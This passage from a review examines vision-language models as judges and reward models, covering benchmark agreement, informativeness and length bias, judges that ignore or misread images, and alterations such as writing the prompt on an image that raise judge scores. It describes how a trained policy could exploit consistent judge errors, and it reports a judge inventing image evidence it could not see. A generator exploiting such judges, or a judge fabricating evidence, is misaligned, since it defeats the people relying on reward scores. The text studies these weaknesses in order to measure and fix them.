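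Agreement also depends on how the score is extracted. On generated images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4% when it had to write a verdict. VQAScore, which used the same model in this test but took the probability of "yes", scored about 8 points higher. HPSv3, which starts from the same model and adds training on human preferences, scored about 2 points more than VQAScore. In image editing, EditReward, also built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 67.2% on edits of single images, slightly ahead of the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B at 66.4%.

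Accuracy also varied within each task. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 84.6% of verdicts about edits that add or change text, but on only 68.5% of verdicts about edits that combine several images.

A smaller judge may since have overtaken Gemini 3 Pro. *MJ1* (March 2026) reports that a trained judge with 3 billion active parameters, meaning those used for each token, achieved the best result on the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro came second in that comparison, averaging 76.3% over the four tasks.

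### How selection changes the numbers

Hu and colleagues removed many of the pairs on which people disagreed before calculating human agreement on the first three tasks. The resulting figure was 95.6%, which makes the best judge look about 20 points worse than a person. Annotators recorded their preferences on a seven-point scale, and the researchers dropped pairs whose ratings were more than four points apart, whose average was close to the middle, or whose majority vote was a tie. This left 3,000 of about 5,900 pairs.

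Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agreed makes the labels more reliable, but it also automatically raises the measured agreement among people. If three people flipped coins and the researchers kept only the unanimous results, the agreement rate would be 100%. Leaving out ties also raised human agreement in the text study by Zheng and colleagues. Having new annotators judge a random sample of the unfiltered pairs would give a better estimate of human performance.

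A second filter removed pairs that judges found easy. Before annotation, nine models judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if at least 90% of the 18 verdicts were the same. If near-unanimous judges are usually right, this filter lowers every judge's score. For example, if half the original pairs were easy and a judge was right on 95% of them, a score of 74.4% on the other half would mean about 85% overall.

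Filtering out disputed pairs raises a judge's score and filtering out easy ones lowers it, so the 74.4% does not estimate how often Gemini 3 Pro would agree with people on ordinary outputs. The ranking of the judges is more trustworthy than their exact scores, but it may slightly favor judges that were not among the nine filtering models, because every remaining pair had at least two dissenting verdicts from those nine. The nine included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Gemini 3 Pro.

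### Pairs from the same generator

In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, both outputs come from the same model in 57.4% of pairs, and judges were less accurate on these pairs in all three generation tasks. In text-to-image generation, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.7% when the two images came from different models and 70.4% when they came from the same one. GPT-5 fell from 75.6% to 66.8%, and Qwen3-VL-32B from 71.0% to 59.1%. GRPO also compares outputs from a single model, so the same-model scores are a better guide to a judge's value in training, although the filters affect these scores too.

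Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote helps very little. Hu and colleagues found that nine votes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 71.3% to only 72.5% and did not improve the Qwen3-VL models. Li and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with a gain of 2.4 points for GPT-4o and losses for some open models. If a judge that is right 71% of the time made its mistakes independently, a vote over nine attempts would be right more than 90% of the time. So most of a judge's errors are consistent, and a policy in training can learn to exploit a consistent error more easily than a random one.

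One consistent error is a preference for answers that contain images. In the reasoning task, an answer can include sketches or processed images as well as text. The table gives accuracy when one answer was right and the other wrong, and only one of them contained images:

| Judge | Right answer contains images | Right answer is text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 40.0% |
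| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5% | 10.5% |

When the right answer was text only, GPT-4.1 chose the answer with images more than 80% of the time. Each figure comes from only 100 pairs, but the gaps are much too large to be noise. Training with such a judge would reward a policy for adding images whether or not they helped.

### Whose preferences the judge matches

The "people" in these studies are mostly researchers and paid annotators. Who they are matters more for questions of taste, on which groups can differ reliably, than for tasks such as counting cats. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured such a difference using 626 generated images, half showing American and half mainland Chinese versions of things such as food, clothing and buildings. Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, rated each image from 1 to 5 in response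 to a question about it. Many Americans, for example, associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many people in China associate it with fresh, reliable meals.

Each group was internally consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement for more than two raters, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86 for the American annotators and 0.74 for the Chinese annotators. But the correlation between the groups' ratings was −0.12, and they differed by 1.77 points on average. The groups did agree on which culture each image showed, so their disagreement was about how to evaluate it. Averaging their ratings would hide this disagreement. If the Americans gave an image 1 and the Chinese annotators gave it 5, a judge that gave it 3 would match the average but be two points away from each group.

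The researchers tested six judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-Flash. On Chinese images, the judges' ratings differed from the Chinese annotators' by an average of 0.94 points and from the American annotators' by 1.83. On American images, the judges' ratings were slightly closer to the Americans'.

Lee and colleagues attribute much of this result to how rarely the judges gave low ratings. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were 1 or 2. Americans gave many of the Chinese images low ratings, so a judge that rarely goes below 3 will match the more generous Chinese annotators by default. The result therefore doesn't show that the judges generally have Chinese tastes. Judges from Chinese developers leaned only slightly further toward the Chinese ratings than judges from American developers.

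The lean was hard to correct. Telling the judges to take an American perspective helped, but on Chinese images five of the six were still closer to the Chinese ratings. Showing the judges five example ratings moved them slightly further from the American annotators, even when the examples came from Americans.

The study has only ten annotators, and its authors chose questions likely to divide the two groups, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are in ordinary use. A test with 30 pairs of real photographs showed the same pattern, but weaker. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. A developer who trains on a single score has to choose which group's preferences to reward, or accept the judge's default.

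### Agreement and best-of-N results

Li's and Hu's groups both checked whether judges that agree more with people also select better outputs. Li and colleagues had two vision-language models produce eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, and had each of six judges pick the best. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated with the improvement in scores at 0.95 for one model and 0.91 for the other. With GPT-4o as the judge, one model's score rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

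Hu and colleagues did the same with seven judges on four tasks and found correlations above 0.8 for every task and generator. Using GPT-5 to choose among eight images raised FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench, which tests how well images match complex prompts, from 73% to 79%. Choosing among eight answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the reasoning test EMMA from 32% to 45%.

These gains are useful, but the correlations are less certain than they look. With only six judges, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.99. VL-RewardBench also takes some of its reasoning pairs from MMMU-Pro, so the benchmark and the outcome overlap. Hu and colleagues removed the overlapping pairs in one of their tasks, and left out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges because researchers often use those models to grade the results. On questions with known answers, a strong judge may also succeed because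 it can solve the problem itself, but that ability doesn't help it choose the more appealing picture.

Best-of-N is also an easier test for a judge than training, because the generator never learns to exploit the judge. A judge's rank on a benchmark may not predict how useful it is as a reward.

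## Grading answers by their text instead of the image

On ordinary data, a judge can agree with people on most pairs of answers while making little use of the image. Good answers tend to be fluent, specific and well explained, and a judge can detect these qualities from the text alone. But it will choose the wrong answer when the more fluent and detailed one describes something that isn't in the image.

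Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, give the example of a photo of a park bench with a question asking for the park's name. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and claims it appears on the bench. People chose the first answer, but the model judge chose the second. When the researchers asked the same model for the park's name directly, it answered that the name wasn't shown in the image.

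Common judging instructions make this more likely. Under the usual wording, which goes back to the text-only study by Zheng and colleagues, the judge considers accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Only accuracy requires the judge to check the image. Zou and colleagues group the other four under "informativeness", meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. An answer that makes a false claim about the image can still win on all four.

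If a judge rewards detail without checking it against the image, a captioner gets the same reward for mentioning a dog's blue collar whether or not the dog is wearing one. This matters for training because invented details are easy to produce.

### Removing the image

The simplest test is to run a judge on the same pairs with and without the image. Zou and colleagues define the image reliance score as the difference:

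$$\text{IRS} = \text{accuracy with the image} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Without the image, GPT-4o's accuracy on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark fell by only 0.99 points, from 66.45% to 65.46%. On VL-RewardBench it fell from 61.1% to 57.9%. None of the six models tested lost much more than four points on either benchmark, and two did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

A low score shows that the image added very little accuracy. It doesn't prove that the judge ignores the image, because the score is a net figure. If the image corrected 11% of a judge's verdicts and made another 10% wrong, the score would be 1 point even though the image had changed about a fifth of the verdicts.

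To find out what the judges were relying on, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. Human annotators made the same choice on 91% of a sample from one benchmark and 94% of a sample from the other. In 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, people had preferred the more informative answer. In the remaining 32%, informativeness was misleading. Informativeness bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between these two groups:

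$$\text{IB} = \text{accuracy on helpful pairs} - \text{accuracy on misleading pairs}$$

GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the helpful pairs and 26.3% of the misleading ones, a bias of 59 points. Weighting each figure by the size of its group gives back the overall accuracy:

$$0.68 \times 85.3 + 0.32 \times 26.3 \approx 66.4$$

If the two groups were the same size, the accuracy would be only about 56%. A rule that always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the original benchmark, slightly better than GPT-4o does when it is given the image.

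The bias was 52.9 points for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.5 for Phi-4-multimodal. A small bias doesn't mean a judge is accurate, since a coin flip would have no bias. Phi-4-multimodal, the least biased of the three, was right on only 59.2% of all pairs.

The judges did use the image to some extent where they needed it. Including the image helped every model more on misleading pairs than on helpful ones, and removing it raised the informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points.

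There are two reasons to treat the 59-point gap with some caution. First, the misleading pairs may be harder for reasons unrelated to informativeness, which would account for part of the gap. Second, the researchers found many labeling errors in both benchmarks and corrected them by hand before testing. In one pair, the answer labeled as better counted 27 flags in a photo with many more, but the researchers judged the other answer, "too many to count", to be better. Corrections like this can move pairs from the helpful group to the misleading one. Because the researchers who made them were also proposing the bias, an independent relabeling would be more convincing.

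### How much of the bias is length

More informative answers are usually longer, so the judges might be favoring length rather than informativeness. When Zou and colleagues sorted the pairs by length instead of informativeness, GPT-4o's accuracy gap was 32.9 points, compared with 59 for informativeness. They then had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordy phrasing, without adding information, and kept only the pairs whose answers ended up within five words of each other in length. The informativeness bias fell from 59 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B. By this estimate, length accounts for about a quarter of GPT-4o's bias and two-fifths of LLaVA's.

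Padding the shorter answers could have distorted the test by making them repetitive, a fair reason to reject them, but judges don't seem to penalize filler. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) added redundant sentences to 200 answers without changing their meaning and had five judges compare each padded answer with the original, in both orders. Some judges strongly favored the padded versions.

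This result also suggests that length has its own effect, since the filler contained no new information. Zou and colleagues' claim that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias is therefore probably too strong. Controlling only for length will leave most of the problem in place, but a developer who controls only for informativeness may still reward wordiness.

### Black and unrelated images

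The main part of *MM-JudgeBias* tests judges that score one answer at a time. A judge first rates an answer from 1 to 10 with the right question and image. It then rates the same answer after the researchers have replaced the image or the question, and its score should fall. For an original score $y$ and a new score $\hat{y}$, the measure is called Bias-Deviation:

$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1} \;\middle|\; y > 1\right]$$

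This is the average drop as a share of the largest possible drop. A fall from 9 to 8 counts as 1/8, or 0.125, and a fall from 9 to 1 counts as 1. Despite the name, a higher number is better. The benchmark has 1,804 samples from 29 sources, with about 200 for each type of change. The results for some of the 26 models were:

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
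| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.989 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.992 |

Every judge in the table was very good at detecting when an answer didn't fit the question, which only requires comparing two texts. GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by the maximum possible amount when the question was wrong, but by less than a third of the possible amount when the image was wrong.

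The lowest figures may be mostly noise. Bias-Deviation includes only falls in score, so random variation pushes it above zero. If a judge that first gave a 9 were equally likely to give an 8 or a 10 the second time, its Bias-Deviation would be about 0.06, which is higher than GPT-4.1 mini's result for black images.

In one case, the task was to keep a running total of the numbers along a drawn spiral, resetting to zero after each 5. The answer was 6, because the numbers after the last 5 were 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.1 scored this answer 10 out of 10 with both the real image and a black one. In its feedback for the black image, it wrote that the spiral in the image confirmed the sequence, so a developer reading the explanation would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

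Other judges identified the problem but disregarded it. When Lee and colleagues replaced a scanned budget with a photo of elephants, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct stated in its feedback that the image showed elephants and contained no financial data. But it concluded that this didn't affect the task and that the answer's arithmetic was correct.

Letting the judge reason before it answered usually helped. On black images, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.539 to 0.680 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 0.113 to 0.391. Larger judges did not reliably score higher. LLaVA-Critic, a VLM trained specifically to judge, scored 0.238 at 7 billion parameters and 0.147 at 72 billion.

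Agreement with people was also a poor predictor of how judges scored on black images. GPT-5 was one of the best judges on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, but the closely related GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini both scored below 0.2 on black images.

### Whether a black image is a fair probe

A judge given a black image might reasonably treat it as a failed upload and grade the text as best it can, especially since the original instructions required a score. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three judges that were allowed to answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so in only 8.8% of the black-image cases, and its Bias-Deviation on the rest was 0.123, compared with 0.111 originally. It answered "N/A" 87.3% of the time when both the image and the question were missing, so it could decline to give a score but rarely did when only the image was missing.

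A more serious objection is that a judge can partly assess some of the answers without the image. One question is whether a building described as being for large-scale logistics is more likely to have a facade of textured brick or smooth metal paneling. The answer, smooth metal, is a good guess for any warehouse. A judge that lowers its score from 9 to 6 because it can't confirm the guess is being reasonable, but its Bias-Deviation would be only 0.375. The ideal score on this benchmark is therefore below 1, and the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 may partly reflect how harshly each scores a plausible guess. However, this objection doesn't justify giving a perfect score to an answer that reads numbers off a spiral the judge can't see.

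Passing this test matters less for training than failing it, because a judge that notices a missing photo can still miss a wrong color in a caption. In GRPO, the judge compares captions of the same real photo, and those captions may differ only in the color of a frisbee.

### Misreading the image or trusting the answer

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) study small errors of this kind in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took correct answers and had a model change one visual detail, such as a color, a count or a position, while keeping the wording and reasoning as close to the original as possible. The judge had to prefer the original. The two answers are almost equally fluent and detailed, so informativeness does little to help the judge choose between them.

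A judge can fail this test by misreading the image, or by reading it correctly and still preferring the wrong answer. To tell these apart, the researchers also asked the judge a direct question about the image. They classed the error as misperception if the judge got that question wrong too, and otherwise concluded that it had relied on the answer's description over its own reading of the image.

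Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong answer in 30.5% of cases. This includes 14.0% of cases where it had misread the image and 16.4% where it answered the direct question correctly. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a VLM trained to judge, chose the wrong answer in 23.5% of cases, including 9.4% where it had misread the image and 14.1% where it answered the direct question correctly. For both judges, more than half of the errors happened on images they could apparently read, so a better vision system alone might not fix those errors.

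The word "apparently" is needed because a direct question tells the model where to look, while a judge reading a long answer has to choose which of many details to check. The judge may never have checked the frisbee's color, which is a different failure from checking the color and then trusting the answer anyway. The model could also get the direct question right by luck. Both problems would make the judge look more deferential than it is. The two baseline judges also had only 7 billion parameters each, so the split could be quite different in larger models.

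The researchers also made a third version of each answer that contained both the visual error and faulty reasoning. The baseline judges distinguished this version from the original more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy dropped by more than 10% when the only error was visual. Benchmarks whose wrong answers also contain faulty reasoning will therefore overstate how well a judge checks the image.

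### Changing how the judge works

The easiest fix is to change the judge's instructions. Lee and colleagues told judges to break the task into criteria and inspect the question, image and answer separately before giving a score. On black images, this raised GPT-5 mini's Bias-Deviation from 0.111 to 0.372 and LLaVA-Critic-7B's from 0.238 to 0.453. But it lowered GPT-5 mini's result for unrelated questions from 0.995 to 0.852, and it made all three judges in this experiment less stable under changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as brightness adjustments. Simply telling judges to check every input had a smaller effect on GPT-5 mini and made LLaVA-Critic worse, at 0.172.

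Another approach is to give the judge a reference answer. This worked well when Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade math answers, since it could solve each problem first and compare its solution with the answer. Zou and colleagues tried this with images. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on misleading pairs but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% on helpful pairs, and overall accuracy fell slightly. A math problem usually has one right answer, while a correct answer about an image can include many details that the reference leaves out. In one case, the judge rejected an answer for giving the position of a road sign, which was correct but missing from the reference.

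Their solution, BIRCH, builds the reference from the answers themselves:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image and corrects or removes unsupported claims. For example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the image doesn't confirm the exact model.
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single reference.
3. It compares the original answers with this reference.

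The reference now includes every detail from either answer, whether unchanged, corrected, or with an explanation of why the judge removed it. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, it improved on both kinds of pairs, to 90.1% on helpful pairs and 45.3% on misleading ones. If there were equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy would be about 68%, up from 56%.

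That is a large gain for a method that needs no training, but 45.3% is still worse than guessing. GPT-4o still usually chooses the more informative answer when it shouldn't. Some errors survive the correction step, as when a judge left "5.2 million" in the reference although the correct figure was 5,200 million. In another case, the judge picked the wrong answer even though the reference was accurate. Weak models also gained less, because they have to find the errors themselves. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved by only about three points on each benchmark.

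As evidence that the references are accurate, Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate their correctness. Those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.38, compared with 3.10 and 3.21 for the original answers. But the references combine the details of both, so a judge with informativeness bias would rate them highly even if they contained errors.

BIRCH also roughly doubles the time per comparison, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds in a test with an 8-billion-parameter judge on one GPU. The extra time accumulates in online training because each reference depends on the two answers being compared. Comparing every pair of eight captions would require 28 references as well as 28 verdicts.

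### Changing what the judge learns

Training the judge to check the image avoids this extra work at judging time. Park and colleagues built a training set of about 3,000 examples from their edited answers. Each example has a correct answer, a version with a visual error, and a version with both a visual error and faulty reasoning. They used GRPO to train the judge to rank the three, with a reward equal to the share of the three pairs it orders correctly, so one wrong pair gives a reward of 2/3. The reward is 0 if the judge's response has invalid formatting. The researchers created the errors themselves, so they knew the right order without human labels.

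The resulting judges are called Perception-Judge. On the test with a single changed detail, the version built on Flex-Judge cut the error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%. Misperceptions fell from 9.4% to 6.7%, and errors on images the judge could read fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. But the training examples contain the same kind of edit as the test, so the judge may have partly learned to recognize edited answers.

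The improvement on ordinary answers was smaller. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the version built on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking went from 66.3% to 69.1% on pairs without ties, and the average distance between its rankings and people's fell from 0.498 to 0.444. Park and colleagues also claim that their judges match GPT-4o at scoring, with average correlations of 0.466 and 0.457 compared with GPT-4o's 0.439. GPT-4o's figure is the average of the correlations listed for the benchmark's 14 datasets, but the same calculation gives only 0.350 and 0.381 for the two Perception-Judge models, so GPT-4o still seems to be ahead.

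It is also unclear how much the edited answers contributed. In runs of 10,000 training examples each, Flex-Judge's score on pairs without ties rose from 62.3% to 64.1% with ordinary preference pairs, to 64.4% with pairs of edited answers, and to 64.8% with rankings of all three versions. Ordinary preference data therefore accounted for most of the gain on this measure. The method also needs proprietary models to produce its training data, and more computation than DPO.

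Reward models trained on preference pairs can also learn the text-only shortcut from their data. If people prefer the more informative answer in 68% of pairs, a model can predict 68% of the labels by always choosing that answer, without looking at the images, and training will push it toward that rule. Zou and colleagues cite *The Devil Is in the Details* (Zichao Li and others, 2025), which found that relying on text-only patterns makes multimodal reward models generalize worse. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by shifting the training distribution toward examples that require understanding the image.

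One way to do this is to give more weight to the pairs on which the shortcut fails. If the shortcut works on 68% of pairs and fails on 32%, each pair where it fails would need about 2.1 times the weight of a pair where it works. The shortcut would then be right on half of the weighted data, so the model would have to find a better way to judge the pairs.

This approach is weakened by labeling errors, which can look like failures of the shortcut. If 5% of labels were wrong at random, then with the same 68% to 32% split, about 10% of the pairs on which the shortcut seems to fail would be mislabeled, compared with about 2% of the remaining pairs. If the shortcut predicted 90% of people's true preferences, almost a third of its apparent failures would be labeling errors, and giving those pairs extra weight would teach the model the wrong preferences. Full balancing could also teach the reward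 model to ignore informativeness, even though people often have good reason to prefer informative answers.

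## What judges fail to see in generated images

Model judges are fairly good at checking whether a generated image contains the right objects, but they often miss an extra leg, a warped tennis racket or two bodies that merge. The first VLM judges had this weakness too. *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4V struggled to detect visual errors and scored images higher than people did for visual clarity, which included freedom from artifacts.

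### Where the detail goes

An image passes through four stages before a VLM outputs a judgment, and each stage can lose information. Suppose a generator draws a street violinist in an image 1,024 pixels wide, with one hand 80 pixels across.

The first stage is resizing. The version of CLIP that takes 224 by 224 pixel images shrinks the hand to about 17 pixels and each finger to three or four. Two fused fingers may then look the same as two fingers held together. The strokes that distinguish "BAKERY" from "BAKFRY" on a distant sign can also disappear. Many newer VLMs accept larger images and so lose less detail at this stage.

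The encoder then cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. In that version of CLIP, each patch covers a square of the original about 146 pixels wide, so the whole hand can fit inside one. The numbers have to summarize everything in the patch, which makes small parts hard to count. Counting also gets harder when one object spans several patches.

The third problem is that the encoder's training may not teach it to keep the details a judge needs. Most encoders learn by matching images to captions, and captions that mention a hand rarely give the number of fingers. Captions also give the encoder little reason to record which attribute belongs to which object. If the other captions in a training batch describe unrelated photos, the words "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" are enough to match an image of a red cube and a blue sphere to its caption. An image of a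 blue cube and a red sphere can therefore get nearly the same vector.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) gives direct evidence of this loss. The researchers searched for "CLIP-blind" pairs, images that CLIP represents almost identically but that DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, represents differently. They wrote questions about the visible differences and gave a model credit only if it answered correctly for both images. All the VLMs they tested, including GPT-4V, struggled with these simple questions.

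Finally, the language model that interprets the encoder's output has learned what objects usually look like. If it recognizes a dog, it may default to four legs without counting them.

### Familiar objects with the wrong number of parts

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this last stage with images such as a five-legged dog and an Adidas-style logo with four stripes. The five models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered ones, average counting accuracy was 17%, and it was 1% for birds with a third leg. About 76% of the answers about altered subjects were what common knowledge would suggest.

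Newer models do better but still fail often. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 554 pairs of normal and altered images, with four answer choices per question. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. In 77% of the errors on altered images, the model gave the usual number for that object, so most errors were not random miscounts.

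Models gave the usual number of parts more often when a part had been removed (64% to 67% of images) than when one had been added (22% to 36%). A judge may therefore be more likely to accept a three-legged horse than a five-legged one.

The encoder can't be responsible for all of this, because Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models' internal activations partly contained the evidence needed for the right answer. Amplifying attention to the relevant parts reduced the errors. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that recognizing the object in the picture triggers the assumption. These tests also asked directly about the altered part, a hint that a judge rating an entire image doesn't get.

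### Clean and defective images from the same prompt

Hong and colleagues tested reward models on defects in generated images. They assembled 202 pairs, each with one clean image and one that people had marked as containing artifacts, both for the same prompt. A reward model earned 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring the defective image higher:

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
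|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

With 202 pairs, random guessing has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so HPS may be no better than chance. Aesthetic Score, which predicts beauty from CLIP's features, did worse than chance. The images in a pair could also differ in color or composition, which may have led a scorer trained on appeal to prefer the defective one.

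The ties come from what the other models measure and how they score it. Grounding DINO is an object detector whose reward depends on whether it finds the objects in the prompt, so it can find a bird and a pair of scissors even if the scissors are bent into an impossible shape. ORM is a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a mangled object can still match. UnifiedReward is a VLM that writes out its scores, which makes ties common.

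Counting a tie as half a point obscures the difference between a tie, which gives no training signal, and a wrong score, which rewards the defect. When UnifiedReward and Grounding DINO scored the two images differently, they favored the clean one 78% of the time, compared with 68% for ImageReward. HPS scored the defective image higher in 47% of pairs, while Grounding DINO did so in 6%. But neither reliably discourages defects, and generators trained on these rewards continued to produce them.

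A VLM can do better if the developer asks it directly about defects. Hong and colleagues' own reward, which uses a 7-billion-parameter VLM with an instruction optimized for finding artifacts, reached 0.80.

### Alignment, quality, safety and bias

Judges looked much better at spotting defects in *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), which compared CLIP-style scorers with VLMs. All the models date from mid-2024 or earlier. In each cell below, ties count as errors in the first number and are left out of the second, except for bias, which has a single measure.

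| Judge | Alignment with prompt (%) | Image quality (%) | Safety (%) | Bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.1 / 59.5 | 34.4 / 68.4 | 12.7 / 33.3 | 57.4 |
| PickScore | 58.8 / 64.6 | 83.8 / 89.6 | 37.2 / 42.2 | 31.0 |
| HPSv2.1 | 47.3 / 70.1 | 67.3 / 93.5 | 18.8 / 41.3 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22.0 / 50.8 | 12.4 / 51.6 | 24.8 / 50.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 / 62.5 | 97.6 / 98.7 | 35.3 / 100.0 | 65.8 |
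| Gemini Ultra | 67.2 / 69.0 | 55.7 / 96.7 | 13.1 / 95.1 | 55.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that small scoring models judge text-image alignment and image quality better than open VLMs do, while VLMs are better at judging safety and bias. In the expanded version, *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025) add the categories of composition and visualization and report the same contrast.

The safety result makes sense, because training a scorer to measure appeal or fit with the prompt doesn't specifically teach it to mark down violent images. GPT-4o scored about 65% of the pairs as ties and chose the safe image in all the others. As a safety reward, it would be precise but would often fail to separate safe images from unsafe ones.

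The bias result is weaker. The judge scored how likely people of different ages, races and genders were to have a given occupation, and a pair of scores counted as correct if they were nearly equal. A judge that gave every image the same score would therefore get 100%. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest bias accuracy of any judge, but its accuracy in the other three categories was close to chance. Some other numbers also need caution. Claude 3 Opus's alignment accuracy is higher with ties counted as errors (57.1%) than with ties left out (55.9%), which is impossible if both figures come from the same verdicts.

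These results differ most from Hong and colleagues' on quality. HPSv2.1 was right on 93.5% of the untied quality pairs here, while HPS scored 0.53 on their artifact pairs. The source of the defects probably explains much of this gap. Chen and colleagues blurred some images and used an inpainting model to distort a hand, face or limb in others. Blur affects large areas, so it remains visible after resizing, and inpainting leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Hong and colleagues used defects produced by image generators, which are closer to what a judge scores in training. However, they selected the pairs themselves while developing a remedy, so their test may be unusually hard.

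### Which properties decide the verdict

A judge can prefer the same image as people do but base its choice on different properties. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present. People's overall preferences correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of objects, which did correlate strongly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall verdicts. GPT-4o's attribute ratings were only weakly related to each other.

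One possible reason is that most images from current generators contain the right objects, so people choose between them based on other qualities. The correlations are also noisier because only one person rated each pair. But the result is consistent with an encoder trained on captions, since captions mention objects most.

To test anatomy separately, the researchers rendered 3D human bodies, half with normal joint angles and half with impossible ones, and asked whether each body was correct. A human evaluator was right 78.2% of the time, GPT-4o 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%. The best VLM trained for the task reached only 57.6%, although training raised accuracy on object positions to 91.2%.

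GPT-4o's near-perfect quality score on MJ-Bench doesn't contradict this, because it saw the clean and distorted images together there, and some of the distortions were blur. Models judging the rendered bodies often rejected valid poses such as running or kicking a ball. A reward with this error could teach a generator to draw people standing stiffly.

Parthasarathy and colleagues blame the caption-trained encoders. When they had the models estimate the joint angles before answering, the estimates were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%. This suggests that the encoder preserved some of the necessary information and the language model failed to use it, much as in the counting tests.

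### Alterations that raise the score

Judges can also reward changes that add nothing to an image. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) made 500 images with DALL-E 3 and tried eight alterations on them, including brightening, black borders, boxes around objects, a beauty filter and the words "Reference Image". Eight judges scored how well the original and altered versions matched the prompt.

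Writing the full prompt across the image was the most reliable trick, raising every judge's average score in every category of image. For indoor scenes, GPT-4o's average rose from 1.14 to 1.64 and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 1.11 to 2.30, while GPT-4.1's rose only from 1.78 to 1.89. The judges probably count the words in the picture as evidence that it matches the prompt. Boxes had a less consistent effect, raising GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes to 2.05 but slightly lowering Qwen2.5-VL-32B's.

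The evidence for the subtler alterations is weaker. Hwang and colleagues count an alteration as successful if it raises the average score at all. GPT-4o's average score rose in 68% of combinations of alteration and image category, but random variation would produce a rise in about 50%. Many of the percentage increases also start from very low scores. For example, the 78% increase in GPT-4o's score for animal images with added boxes was about half a point.

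Having judges compare two images didn't remove the problem. In four of the five categories, the original images won no more often than a second set made from the same prompts, but they won more often after being altered.

### Tests of judges from 2026

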